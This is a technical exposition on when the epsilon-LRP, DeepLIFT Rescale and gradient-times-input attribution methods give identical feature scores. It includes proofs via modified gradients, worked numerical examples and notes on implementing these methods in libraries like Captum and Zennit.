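# When epsilon-LRP, DeepLIFT Rescale and gradient times input give the same attributions

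## What the three methods compute

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a trained model. They take one input, such as an image or a row of measurements, and give each of its features a number, which is positive if the feature raised a chosen output and negative if it lowered it. People use these numbers to check what a neural network relies on. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues recall a competition-winning image classifier that turned out to recognise horses by a copyright tag in the picture.

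Dozens of such methods exist, and they often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It is therefore useful to know when methods that compute scores in quite different ways must give the same result. Gradient times input, epsilon-LRP and the Rescale rule of DeepLIFT are three such methods, and their scores agree exactly on some networks but not on others.

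### The network and its gradient

A feed-forward network passes numbers upward through layers of neurons. Neuron $j$ takes the activations $x_i$ of the layer below, multiplies each by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds a bias $b_j$, and applies an activation function $f$ to the result:

$$z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j, \qquad x_j = f(z_j).$$

$z_j$ is the neuron's pre-activation. The most common activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $f(z) = \max(0, z)$. It leaves positive pre-activations unchanged and sets the rest to zero, so its slope is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. The output to explain, $F(x)$, is a single number. In a classifier, it is usually the score of one class before the softmax, the last step, which turns scores into probabilities.

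The gradient of $F$ collects its partial derivatives. Each one, $\partial F / \partial x_i$, measures how fast the output changes when $x_i$ alone changes by a tiny amount. By the chain rule, a path from input $i$ to the output contributes the product of all the weights and all the activation slopes along it, and the derivative is the sum of these products over every path. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write this as

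$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p} \Big( \prod w_p \prod f'(z)_p \Big),$$

where $p$ runs over the paths. Suppose an input feeds two ReLU neurons with weights 2 and −1, and these feed the output with weights 3 and 4. With both neurons active the derivative is 2·1·3 + (−1)·1·4 = 2. If the second neuron falls silent, its slope drops to 0 and the derivative becomes 6. The formula keeps weights and slopes apart, which makes it possible to swap the slopes for other factors and leave the rest alone, and the later proofs do exactly that.

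### Gradient times input

The simplest of the three methods multiplies each input value by its partial derivative:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) found that multiplying the gradient by the input improved on maps of the gradient alone. They interpreted the product as a first-order Taylor approximation (a straight-line estimate) of how much the output would fall if the input went to zero.

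Why multiply by the input at all? Ancona and colleagues answer with a linear model that predicts the total capital $C$ in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2, \qquad x_1 = 100{,}000, \quad x_2 = 1{,}000.$$

The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so it ranks $x_2$ far higher. This is the right ranking for someone with one more dollar to invest, but it does not explain where the capital in this case came from. Gradient times input reverses the ranking, giving $x_1$ a score of 105,000 and $x_2$ a score of 10,000. (The paper mistakenly prints 1,000 for the second product, but its total of 115,000 requires 10,000.) Samek and colleagues also point out that the gradient of a linear model is the same for every input, so it cannot reflect whether a feature was present in a particular case. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) observe in *Axiomatic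 Attribution for Deep Networks* that practitioners already multiply coefficients by feature values when they debug linear models.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) started from a different aim. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced it to break a classifier's output into a sum with one term per pixel, $F(x) \approx \sum_d R_d$. Positive terms represent evidence that an object is present, and negative terms represent evidence against it. LRP sets the output neuron's relevance to the output value, then passes each neuron's relevance down to the neurons that feed it, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels.

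Bach and colleagues ask that the total relevance stay the same from layer to layer, which they call conservation. This requirement leaves a lot open. They describe one rule for a linear classifier that conserves the total perfectly but gives every input the sign of the prediction, so that no feature could ever count against it. The method therefore needs a particular way of dividing relevance, and the first one they propose for neural networks, their equation 56, uses each input's weighted activation $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ as a fraction of the pre-activation:

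$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \, R_j .$$

The relevance $R_i$ of a lower neuron is the sum of the shares it receives from all the neurons above it. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) calls this the z-rule, and *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) calls it LRP-0. The formula does not include the activation function $f$, so relevance passes through it unchanged. The function affects the result only by setting $x_j = f(z_j)$, which enters the weighted activations one layer up.

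Take a neuron with relevance 3 and no bias, whose two inputs contribute 2 and −1 to a pre-activation of 1. The shares are 6 and −3. An input can receive more relevance than the neuron had to give, provided another input offsets it. Now let the contributions be 2 and −1.99 and hold the relevance at 3. The pre-activation is 0.01, and the shares jump to 600 and −597. Bach and colleagues deal with this in their equation 58, the epsilon rule, which adds a stabiliser $\varepsilon \geq 0$ that pushes the denominator away from zero:

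$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j & z_j \geq 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{z_{ij}}{z_j - \varepsilon}\, R_j & z_j < 0 . \end{cases}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shares in the example shrink to about 54.5 and −54.3, and they add up to only 0.27 because the stabiliser absorbs the rest of the 3. The usual remedy is to keep $\varepsilon$ tiny. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), for example, uses 0.001. But *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies 0.1 at every layer to get a smoother distribution.

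The two equation numbers are easy to mix up. Ancona and colleagues prove that epsilon-LRP can be rewritten as a kind of gradient, but they cite equation 56, the rule without a stabiliser, as the epsilon rule, and they assume that $\varepsilon$ is small enough to ignore. Their proof therefore strictly applies to LRP-0, and the result holds for epsilon-LRP in the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

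The treatment of the bias needs even more care. In equations 56 and 58 the denominator is built on the full pre-activation $z_j$, bias included. The shares of the inputs under equation 56 then sum to

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left( 1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j} \right),$$

which is equation 57, and the bias absorbs the difference (or injects some, depending on its sign). Kindermans and colleagues get the same effect by treating the bias as one more input neuron whose activation is always 1. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) likewise counts the bias in every LRP variant it presents. But versions without it circulate too. The introductory example in Bach and colleagues divides by the sum of weighted activations alone, and Shrikumar and colleagues in 2016 quoted a later statement of the rule with no bias in the denominator before adding the assumption that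 it belongs there. On a network with biases these are two different methods. The proofs that tie LRP to gradient times input concern the version that counts the bias.

LRP takes a single step on the investment model. The output relevance is 115,000. The first investment contributes 105,000 of the 115,000 in the denominator, so it receives 105,000, and the second receives 10,000. These scores match those from gradient times input, apart from a negligible correction if $\varepsilon$ is not zero.

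### DeepLIFT and the Rescale rule

DeepLIFT began as a complaint about gradients. A ReLU that does not fire has a slope of zero, yet its silence can carry information, as Shrikumar and colleagues argued in 2016. Sigmoid and tanh functions, which level off at both ends, cause similar trouble for large positive or negative inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give about the smallest possible example, a network with one input and one ReLU:

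$$F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives the only input a score of 0, even though the output is 1 higher than at $x = 0$.

DeepLIFT avoids this by comparing two passes through the network. The user picks a reference input $\bar{x}$ to represent a neutral case, and passing it through the network gives every neuron a reference activation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses an all-zero reference for images of handwritten digits, because the background is zero. For DNA sequences, it uses either the expected frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. DeepLIFT then attributes the output's difference from its reference value, $\Delta t = t - \bar{t}$,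 to the input differences $\Delta x_i$. The contributions $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$ must add up to $\Delta t$, a property the paper calls summation-to-delta.

In practice the method works with multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution per unit of difference, $m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = C_{\Delta x \Delta t} / \Delta x$, which makes it the counterpart of a derivative over a finite step. Multipliers also obey a chain rule of the familiar form:

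$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \sum_j m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j} \, m_{\Delta y_j \Delta t} .$$

What remains is to say what the multiplier is at each kind of operation. For a weighted sum $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$ the Linear rule sets it to the weight $w_i$. The bias is the same in both passes and cancels in the difference, so DeepLIFT never assigns any importance to it. For an activation function $f$ the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in output over the change in input,

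$$m_{\Delta z \Delta y} = \frac{f(z) - f(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}},$$

the average slope of $f$ between the reference pre-activation $\bar{z}$ and the actual one. When the two nearly coincide, the ordinary derivative takes its place, which avoids a division by almost zero. The final score of input $i$ is $\Delta x_i$ times its multiplier with respect to the output. The 2017 paper also introduces a second rule for activation functions, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and can give other scores. The equalities with LRP concern Rescale only.

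For $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, with a reference of 0, DeepLIFT Rescale gives the input a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. Between the reference and the input, the pre-activation $1 - x$ falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU output falls from 1 to 0, so the Rescale multiplier is $(-1)/(-2) = ½$. The weights into and out of the ReLU are both −1, so the multiplier from input to output is also ½. Multiplying this by the input difference of 2 gives the score of 1.

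With a reference of zero, the multipliers for the two investments are the weights, and the scores are again 105,000 and 10,000. With references of 50,000 and 1,000, DeepLIFT would instead score the first investment 52,500 and the second zero, because the second equals its reference. Gradient times input has no adjustable reference, and Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje describe it as implicitly using a reference of all zeros.

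### Completeness, and where the recipes part

Summation-to-delta, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, means that the attributions add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and its value at the reference. Conservation in LRP is meant to ensure the same property, but equation 57 shows that the bias absorbs some of the relevance. Gradient times input does not guarantee completeness, as the flat stretch of the one-ReLU network shows.

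Sundararajan and colleagues designed another method, integrated gradients, which satisfies completeness and often serves as a yardstick for the others. It multiplies each input difference by the gradient averaged along the straight line from the reference to the input:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha .$$

For a linear model, all these methods give feature $i$ the score $w_i x_i$, provided the reference is zero. The model's slope is the same everywhere, so it makes no difference whether a method takes the slope at the input, averages it on the way from zero, or works out each feature's share of the total. Ancona and colleagues prove this agreement. They also prove that setting any group of features to zero in a linear model lowers the output by exactly the sum of that group's scores, a property the scores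 cannot have in general.

With activation functions, this agreement is no longer guaranteed. Gradient times input uses only their slope at the actual input, LRP divides by pre-activations and never takes a derivative, and DeepLIFT needs a second pass through the network. Bach and colleagues presented LRP as distinct from partial derivatives because it works for activation functions that have none. Yet Sarpong and Commey list epsilon-LRP and gradient times input among the known reductions between methods, "on bias-free ReLU networks", while the 2016 derivation by Shrikumar and colleagues requires only that LRP's denominators include the biases. For which networks do the three methods produce the same numbers, and which conditions does each equality need?

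## Networks of linear layers and activation functions: both methods as altered gradients

The equalities between the three methods follow from a result about a wider class of networks. Ancona and colleagues showed that ordinary backpropagation, with each activation function's derivative replaced by another number, yields both epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT Rescale. The result applies to networks that alternate linear layers with activation functions that take a single input. Convolutional layers count as linear because a convolution is a weighted sum in which many weights are zero and others repeat. The result also covers recurrent layers that do not multiply activations together. The activation function can be a ReLU, a tanh or a sigmoid, and the biases can take any value.

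### The modified gradient

In the path sum for the ordinary gradient, Ancona and colleagues keep the weights and put a generic factor $g(z)$ where the slope $f'(z)$ stood:

$$\frac{\partial^g F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p} \Big( \prod w_p \prod g(z)_p \Big).$$

The superscript $g$ marks this as a modified gradient. Choosing $g = f'$ gives back the ordinary one.

Nobody computes the sum path by path. Ten hidden layers of 100 neurons already give $10^{20}$ paths from each input to the output. Backpropagation avoids the problem by grouping them. Every path that leaves neuron $i$ goes first to some neuron $j$ in the next layer, where it picks up the weight $w_{ij}$ and the factor $g(z_j)$, and then continues along one of the paths that start at $j$. Therefore

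$$\frac{\partial^g F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j w_{ij}\, g(z_j)\, \frac{\partial^g F}{\partial x_j}.$$

The recursion starts at the output neuron, whose modified derivative with respect to itself is 1, and moves back toward the input one layer at a time. To prove that an attribution method is a modified gradient, it is enough to show that it obeys this recursion for some choice of $g$.

### Proposition 1: epsilon-LRP

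For epsilon-LRP the factor is the activation function's output divided by its input:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial^g F}{\partial x_i}, \qquad g^{\mathrm{LRP}}(z) = \frac{f(z)}{z}.$$

On a graph of $f$, this is the slope of the line from the origin to the point $(z, f(z))$. The proof neglects the stabiliser $\varepsilon$ and shows by induction, working back from the output, that $R_j = x_j \, \partial^g F / \partial x_j$ holds for every neuron, including the inputs.

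At the output neuron the claim is immediate. LRP sets its relevance to the output value, and the modified derivative of the output with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose the claim holds for all neurons $j$ of one layer, and take a neuron $i$ in the layer below:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_i &= \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j && \text{(the LRP rule)} \\
&= \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, x_j\, \frac{\partial^g F}{\partial x_j} && \text{(the claim for the layer above)} \\
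&= x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{x_j}{z_j}\, \frac{\partial^g F}{\partial x_j} && \text{(regrouping)} \\
&= x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, g^{\mathrm{LRP}}(z_j)\, \frac{\partial^g F}{\partial x_j} && \text{(because } x_j = f(z_j)\text{)} \\
&= x_i\, \frac{\partial^g F}{\partial x_i} && \text{(the recursion).}
\end{aligned}
$$

The third line combines the denominator, the pre-activation $z_j$ from the LRP rule, with the activation $x_j$, which is a factor in the relevance of neuron $j$. The result is $x_j/z_j$, the ratio of the activation function's output to its input. In a layer without an activation function, $x_j$ equals $z_j$, so the ratio is 1. This is usually the case at the output, where the score before the softmax is a weighted sum.

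The same line shows why the bias has to be in the denominator. The quotient $x_j / z_j$ is the activation's output over its input only if $z_j$ is the full pre-activation, bias included. A version of LRP that divides by the weighted activations alone leaves $f(z_j)/(z_j - b_j)$ instead. That is still one number per neuron, so it still defines a modified gradient, but for an active ReLU with a bias it no longer equals 1, and the link to gradient times input breaks. (Ancona and colleagues print the bias inside the sum over inputs when they first state the rule, which read literally would add it once per input. Their proof adds it once, as it should.)

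No step requires the biases to be zero. They may take any value, provided LRP counts them.

The same five-line derivation works with the stabiliser left in, using $f(z)/(z \pm \varepsilon)$ as the factor, so neglecting $\varepsilon$ only simplifies $g$. The ratio $f(z)/z$ is undefined at $z = 0$. Ancona and colleagues note that it approaches $f'(0)$ for functions such as tanh, which pass through the origin, so it stays moderate near zero even without a stabiliser. For a sigmoid, where $f(0)$ is ½, its magnitude grows without limit as $z$ approaches 0.

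A small network makes the proposition easy to check. Let the activation function be the squared ReLU, $f(z) = \max(0, z)^2$, which keeps the arithmetic in whole numbers. The inputs are $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and two hidden neurons A and B feed the output with weight 1 each:

$$z_A = x_1 - x_2 + 2 = 3, \qquad z_B = x_1 + 2x_2 = 4, \qquad F = 3^2 + 4^2 = 25.$$

Under LRP's own rule, A has relevance 9 and B has relevance 16. A passes $\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 9 = 6$ to $x_1$ and $-\tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 9 = -3$ to $x_2$, and the remaining 6 goes to its bias. B passes 8 to each input. The scores are $6 + 8 = 14$ for $x_1$ and $-3 + 8 = 5$ for $x_2$. The proposition gives factors of $9/3 = 3$ for A and $16/4 = 4$ for B, so the modified gradient is $3 + 4 = 7$ for $x_1$ and $-3 + 2 \cdot 4 = 5$ for $x_2$. Multiplying by the inputs gives the same scores, 14 and 5.

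If LRP leaves the bias out of the denominator, the denominator for A is 1 instead of 3, and A passes 18 to $x_1$ and −9 to $x_2$. The scores become 26 and −1, which now add up to the full output of 25, but the second input changes from evidence for the output to evidence against it.

### Proposition 2: DeepLIFT Rescale

For DeepLIFT Rescale the factor is the Rescale multiplier, and the input difference replaces the input:

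$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \cdot \frac{\partial^g F}{\partial x_i}, \qquad g^{\mathrm{DL}}(z) = \frac{f(z) - f(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}}.$$

The proof is shorter because DeepLIFT already works with multipliers. Going from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer takes a weighted sum, whose multiplier under the Linear rule is its ordinary derivative $w_{ij}$, and an activation function, whose multiplier is $g^{\mathrm{DL}}(z_j)$. By the chain rule for multipliers, the multiplier of neuron $i$ with respect to the output $t$ is therefore

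$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \sum_j w_{ij}\, g^{\mathrm{DL}}(z_j)\, m_{\Delta x_j \Delta t}.$$

DeepLIFT's multiplier follows the same recursion as the modified gradient with $g = g^{\mathrm{DL}}$. Both equal 1 at the output, so they agree at every neuron below it. DeepLIFT's score is the multiplier times the input difference.

In the 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, the Linear rule that the proof uses is more elaborate than a single weight. It divides the change in a weighted sum into a positive and a negative part and assigns input $i$ to one of them according to the sign of $w_i \Delta x_i$. If $\Delta x_i$ is zero, each part gets half the weight. Under Rescale, both parts have the same multiplier at the activation function that follows, so the division makes no difference and the two half-weights add up to $w_i$. RevealCancel gives the parts different multipliers, and Proposition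 2 does not cover it.

The chain rule for multipliers needs its own justification, because a multiplier is a ratio of finite changes and the chain rule of calculus does not apply to it. Shrikumar and colleagues define it as a rule and prove that it preserves summation-to-delta. Suppose the contributions of the neurons $y_j$ in one layer add up to $\Delta t$, and the contributions of the inputs $x_i$ to each $y_j$ add up to $\Delta y_j$. Then

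$$\sum_i \Delta x_i \sum_j m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}\, m_{\Delta y_j \Delta t} = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta t} \sum_i \Delta x_i\, m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j} = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta t}\, \Delta y_j = \Delta t.$$

Ancona and colleagues also write DeepLIFT as an LRP-style relevance rule, in which neuron $j$ passes the share $w_{ij}\Delta x_i / \Delta z_j$ of its relevance to input $i$. The five-line proof of Proposition 1 then also proves Proposition 2 if every value is replaced by its difference from the baseline. The bias cancels in $\Delta z_j$ whether or not it is counted, so there is no dispute about DeepLIFT's denominator. Biases still affect the scores because they determine the two points on the activation function between which Rescale measures the slope.

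In the small network, with a reference of zero for both inputs, A has a reference pre-activation of 2 because of its bias, and B has 0. The reference output is $2^2 + 0 = 4$. All three methods now differ only in the factors they use at A and B:

| Method | Factor at A | Factor at B | (Modified) gradient | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6 | 8 | 14, 10 | 28, 10 | 38 |
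| Epsilon-LRP, negligible epsilon | 3 | 4 | 7, 5 | 14, 5 | 19 |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | 5 | 4 | 9, 3 | 18, 3 | 21 |

With the input fixed, each factor is a constant, so a modified gradient is the ordinary gradient of a simpler network in which every activation function multiplies by its factor. With LRP's factors, this network reproduces the neurons' original values, so A turns 3 into 9 and B turns 4 into 16. With Rescale's factors, it reproduces their changes from the reference. A's output rises by 5 when its pre-activation rises by 1, and B's rises by 16 when its pre-activation rises by 4. With the ordinary slopes of 6 and 8, it reproduces only the effects of tiny changes around the actual input.

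The Rescale attributions sum to 21, the output of 25 minus the reference output of 4. The LRP attributions sum to 19 because A's bias absorbed 6 of the output of 25. The gradient times input attributions sum to 38, which corresponds to neither quantity, because the squared ReLU is steeper at the input than at the values leading up to it.

Two methods give the same attributions on a network if their factors are equal at every neuron and they multiply by the same input values. For example, an active ReLU's slope and output-to-input ratio are both 1, which is why LRP matches gradient times input on ReLU networks. The LRP and Rescale factors are equal at a neuron where $\bar{z}$ and $f(\bar{z})$ are both zero, as at B.

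### Rescale as integrated gradients, one neuron at a time

Rescale's factor also has a meaning in terms of ordinary derivatives. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average slope between two points equals the derivative averaged over the interval between them:

$$\frac{f(z) - f(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}} = \int_0^1 f'\big(\bar{z} + \alpha (z - \bar{z})\big)\, d\alpha .$$

At neuron A, the derivative $2z$ rises from 4 at the reference to 6 at the actual input and averages 5. The identity also holds for a ReLU because its single kink does not affect the integral.

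Integrated gradients also averages derivatives between a reference and the input, so the two methods ought to be related. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, prove that for a single neuron they are identical. Take $y = f(\sum_i w_i x_i + b)$ and move all its inputs in a straight line from their reference values to their actual ones. The pre-activation then moves at a constant rate from $\bar{z}$ to $z$, and integrated gradients gives input $i$ the score

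$$\Delta x_i \int_0^1 f'(\bar{z} + \alpha \Delta z)\, w_i \, d\alpha = w_i \Delta x_i \cdot \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z}.$$

The right-hand side is the score from the Linear and Rescale rules together. The printed proof contains two sign errors, which cancel. Deng and colleagues therefore describe DeepLIFT Rescale as a layerwise version of integrated gradients. Their theorem covers only one layer step, not a network that chains many of them.

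In the small network the two methods still agree, and integrated gradients also gives 18 and 3. Every path there crosses only one activation function, so there is only one slope to average. To see them separate, feed the sum of A and B into a third squared ReLU with a bias of −4, chosen to make its reference pre-activation zero. Its pre-activation is $25 - 4 = 21$ and the new output is $21^2 = 441$. Rescale gives the third neuron a factor of $441/21 = 21$ and multiplies the earlier scores by it. Integrated gradients has to average the whole product of slopes along the line:

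| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT Rescale | 378 | 63 | 441 |
| Integrated gradients | 346 | 95 | 441 |

Both methods satisfy completeness, but integrated gradients attributes 50% more to the second input than Rescale does. Let $\alpha$ run from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The derivative of the third neuron's pre-activation with respect to $x_2$ is $14\alpha - 4$, which rises from −4 to 10. The third neuron's own slope is $34\alpha^2 + 8\alpha$, which rises from 0 to 42. This slope is small while the derivative is negative and becomes large only after the derivative turns positive. Integrated gradients multiplies the two at each point and then averages the products, so its attribution reflects how they vary together. Rescale loses this information because it averages each one separately before multiplying.

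A second difference is that when the inputs move along a straight line at a constant rate, the pre-activations deeper in the network do not change at a constant rate. The third neuron's slope averages about 15.3 over $\alpha$, whereas Rescale averages it evenly over the pre-activations from 0 to 21 and gets 21.

In a chain with one input and one neuron per layer, these two differences cancel because the intermediate change $\Delta z$ cancels: $(\Delta y / \Delta z)(\Delta z / \Delta x) = \Delta y / \Delta x$. The disagreement can appear only when the attribution is divided among several inputs. Ancona and colleagues note that the chain rule does not hold in general for average gradients.

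Their experiments suggest that this often matters little on trained networks. They tested networks on handwritten digits, small colour images, ImageNet photographs and film reviews. For each input they set random groups of features to zero, a hundred groups of each size, and measured how well the summed scores of a group correlated with the resulting drop in the output. They conclude that Rescale is a good and faster approximation of integrated gradients, except on a recurrent network that multiplies activations. The test is indirect, because two methods can track the output equally well over large random groups and still disagree about single features, as with 63 and 95 here.

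Rescale takes less computation than integrated gradients. It needs one pass at the reference, then one forward and one backward pass at the input. Integrated gradients needs a gradient at every point of its numerical average, and the R package innsight uses 50 points by default.

### Overriding the backward step

The propositions also show how to implement LRP and Rescale in libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which compute gradients by automatic differentiation. These libraries record each operation during the forward pass, then go through the record in reverse. Each operation has a backward function that multiplies the incoming gradient by the local derivative and passes the result back. LRP and Rescale change only the factor at the activation functions, so it is enough to replace the activation functions' backward function. The library does the rest, including summing over paths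 and running on graphics processors.

That support was worth having. Shrikumar and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with gradient times input rather than with LRP in 2017 partly because they knew of no LRP implementation that ran on graphics processors. A year later, Ancona and colleagues published an override for TensorFlow whose working part is a single line. In pseudocode, the two methods look like this:

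```
forward(z):
    y = f(z)
    store z and y
    return y

backward(gradient_from_above):
    # epsilon-LRP, with sign(0) = 1
    factor = y / (z + epsilon * sign(z))

    # or DeepLIFT Rescale, with f'(z) if z is very close to z_ref
    factor = (y - y_ref) / (z - z_ref)

    return gradient_from_above * factor

# after backpropagating from the chosen output:
scores = x * gradient(F, x)               # epsilon-LRP
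scores = (x - x_ref) * gradient(F, x)     # DeepLIFT Rescale
```

The values `z_ref` and `y_ref` come from the reference pass. The `sign(z)` in the LRP line ensures that epsilon pushes the denominator away from zero. Ancona and colleagues leave it out of their listing and add epsilon to every denominator, which pushes small negative pre-activations toward zero. The override in *How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?*, a documentation page for LXT, a library that applies LRP to transformers, also omits the sign. Its epsilon is $10^{-10}$, so a pre-activation would have to be extremely close to zero for the omission to cause a problem.

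Several current packages follow this approach. The *DeepLift* documentation page for Captum, a PyTorch library for explaining models, cites the gradient formulation of Ancona and colleagues as a basis of its implementation, which supports only the Rescale rule. PyHealth, a library for medical machine learning, stores each activation's input and output during the reference pass. During the actual pass, it attaches a hook, a function that PyTorch calls during the backward pass, to replace the local derivative with the ratio of differences. Zennit, a PyTorch package for LRP and related methods, lets users write their own rules in the same way, since the value a hook returns replaces the gradient passed to the modules below.

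Other packages build a copy of the model with the attribution rules written into its layers. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* places innsight, innvestigate and the original DeepLIFT code in this group, and Captum, Zennit and SHAP among those that use hooks. A copy takes more work because the package has to recognise every layer, even one that only rearranges numbers. It is also slower in some settings, such as fully connected networks with many layers, where innsight took 10 to 15 times as long as Captum and Zennit. But a copy can handle rules that depend on neighbouring layers. The original DeepLIFT code offers RevealCancel as well as Rescale, along with a mode in which the multipliers are the gradients.

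Comparing the two kinds of package is a way to check the theory. The innsight paper did this on 1,600 small, untrained networks with random weights, using ReLU or tanh and with or without biases. For LRP-0 and epsilon-LRP, innsight's scores differed from Captum's and Zennit's by far less than the tolerance of $10^{-6}$. For Rescale, a few differences reached $10^{-3}$, and all those above the tolerance came from tanh networks, which the paper attributes to rounding in neurons on the flat parts of the tanh curve. Small random networks are a fair test of whether two programs compute the same quantity, though not of how useful the scores are.

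An override fails silently when it misses an activation function. Programs often use a list to find the functions to override. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, from the documentation of the genomics toolkit tangermeme, warns that custom layers, and even built-in ones, keep their ordinary gradient if they are not on the list, which makes the attributions wrong. Hooks on PyTorch modules also miss activations written as plain function calls, such as `torch.exp(x)`. Captum now includes a separate override for such calls.

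For Rescale, checking completeness can reveal many of these mistakes. If a program misses neuron A in the two-neuron network, A keeps its ordinary slope of 6 instead of 5. The scores become 20 and 2, and their sum of 22 does not match the output difference of 21. This check is not as simple for LRP on a network with biases, because the sum of the scores falls short of the output even when the program is correct. The check would also need to compute the relevance that each bias absorbs and add it back, as with the 6 that brings 19 up to 25.

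## ReLU networks without biases: all three methods give the same scores

If a ReLU network has no biases, a given feature gets the same score from gradient times input, epsilon-LRP with a negligible epsilon, and DeepLIFT Rescale with a reference of all zeros. This is because the three methods use the same factor at every activation function and multiply by the same input values.

For an active ReLU, the ratio $f(z)/z$ and the slope $f'(z)$ are both 1, and for an inactive one both are 0. LRP multiplies by the ratio where the gradient uses the slope, and the two are equal at every non-zero $z$, so epsilon-LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input. These two methods also match on networks with biases, provided LRP includes the biases in $z$.

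DeepLIFT's half needs the two extra conditions. If all the inputs are zero and there are no biases, every weighted sum in the first layer is zero. The ReLU of zero is zero, so the second layer also receives only zeros, and the same happens in every layer up to the output. Every hidden neuron then has a reference value of 0, and the Rescale factor reduces to LRP's:

$$\frac{f(z) - f(0)}{z - 0} = \frac{f(z)}{z}.$$

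The input difference $x_i - 0$ is $x_i$, so the final multiplication is the same too. Ancona and colleagues state both halves of this result as Proposition 3. The second half, that LRP and DeepLIFT agree, holds for bias-free networks with any activation function where $f(0) = 0$. With tanh, for example, the two methods agree with each other but not with gradient times input.

At exactly $z = 0$ the ratio is 0/0 and the ReLU has no derivative. Bias-free networks reach this point often, for instance wherever a convolution covers only pixels with value 0. The choice of factor there does not affect any score, because every path from such a neuron to the input either passes through a neuron with a negative pre-activation, whose factor is 0, or ends at a feature whose value is 0. The choice matters only if non-zero contributions cancel exactly.

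### One network worked through

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + 3h_2.$$

At $x = (2, 1)$ the pre-activations are 3 and −1, so $h_1 = 3$, $h_2 = 0$ and $y = 3$.

**Gradient times input.** Only $h_1$ is active, so the partial derivatives are 2 and −1. Multiplying by the inputs gives $2 \cdot 2 = 4$ and $1 \cdot (-1) = -1$.

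**LRP.** The output starts with a relevance of 3. All of it goes to $h_1$, because $h_2$ contributed $3 \cdot 0 = 0$ to the output. The inputs contributed 4 and −1 to $h_1$'s pre-activation of 3, so they receive $\tfrac{4}{3} \cdot 3 = 4$ and $-\tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 3 = -1$.

**DeepLIFT Rescale.** Every value in the reference pass is zero, so the factor is $(3 - 0)/(3 - 0) = 1$ at $h_1$ and $(0 - 0)/(-1 - 0) = 0$ at $h_2$. The multipliers from the inputs to the output are therefore 2 and −1. Multiplying these by the input differences, 2 and 1, gives scores of 4 and −1.

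The scores add up to the output of 3. Other inputs activate other neurons, and the methods still agree:

| Input | Active neurons | $y$ as a function of the inputs | Scores | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | $h_1$ | $2x_1 - x_2$ | 4, −1 | 3 |
| (2, 3) | $h_1$ and $h_2$ | $-x_1 + 2x_2$ | −2, 6 | 4 |
| (1, 3) | $h_2$ | $-3x_1 + 3x_2$ | −3, 9 | 6 |

As long as the same neurons stay active, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the scores are the terms of that sum. Kindermans and colleagues describe the network as a "data-point specific function generator". Unlike the investment model, which had one set of coefficients for all inputs, a ReLU network has a different set for each pattern of active neurons. But at any one input, the three methods agree for the same reason as in the linear model.

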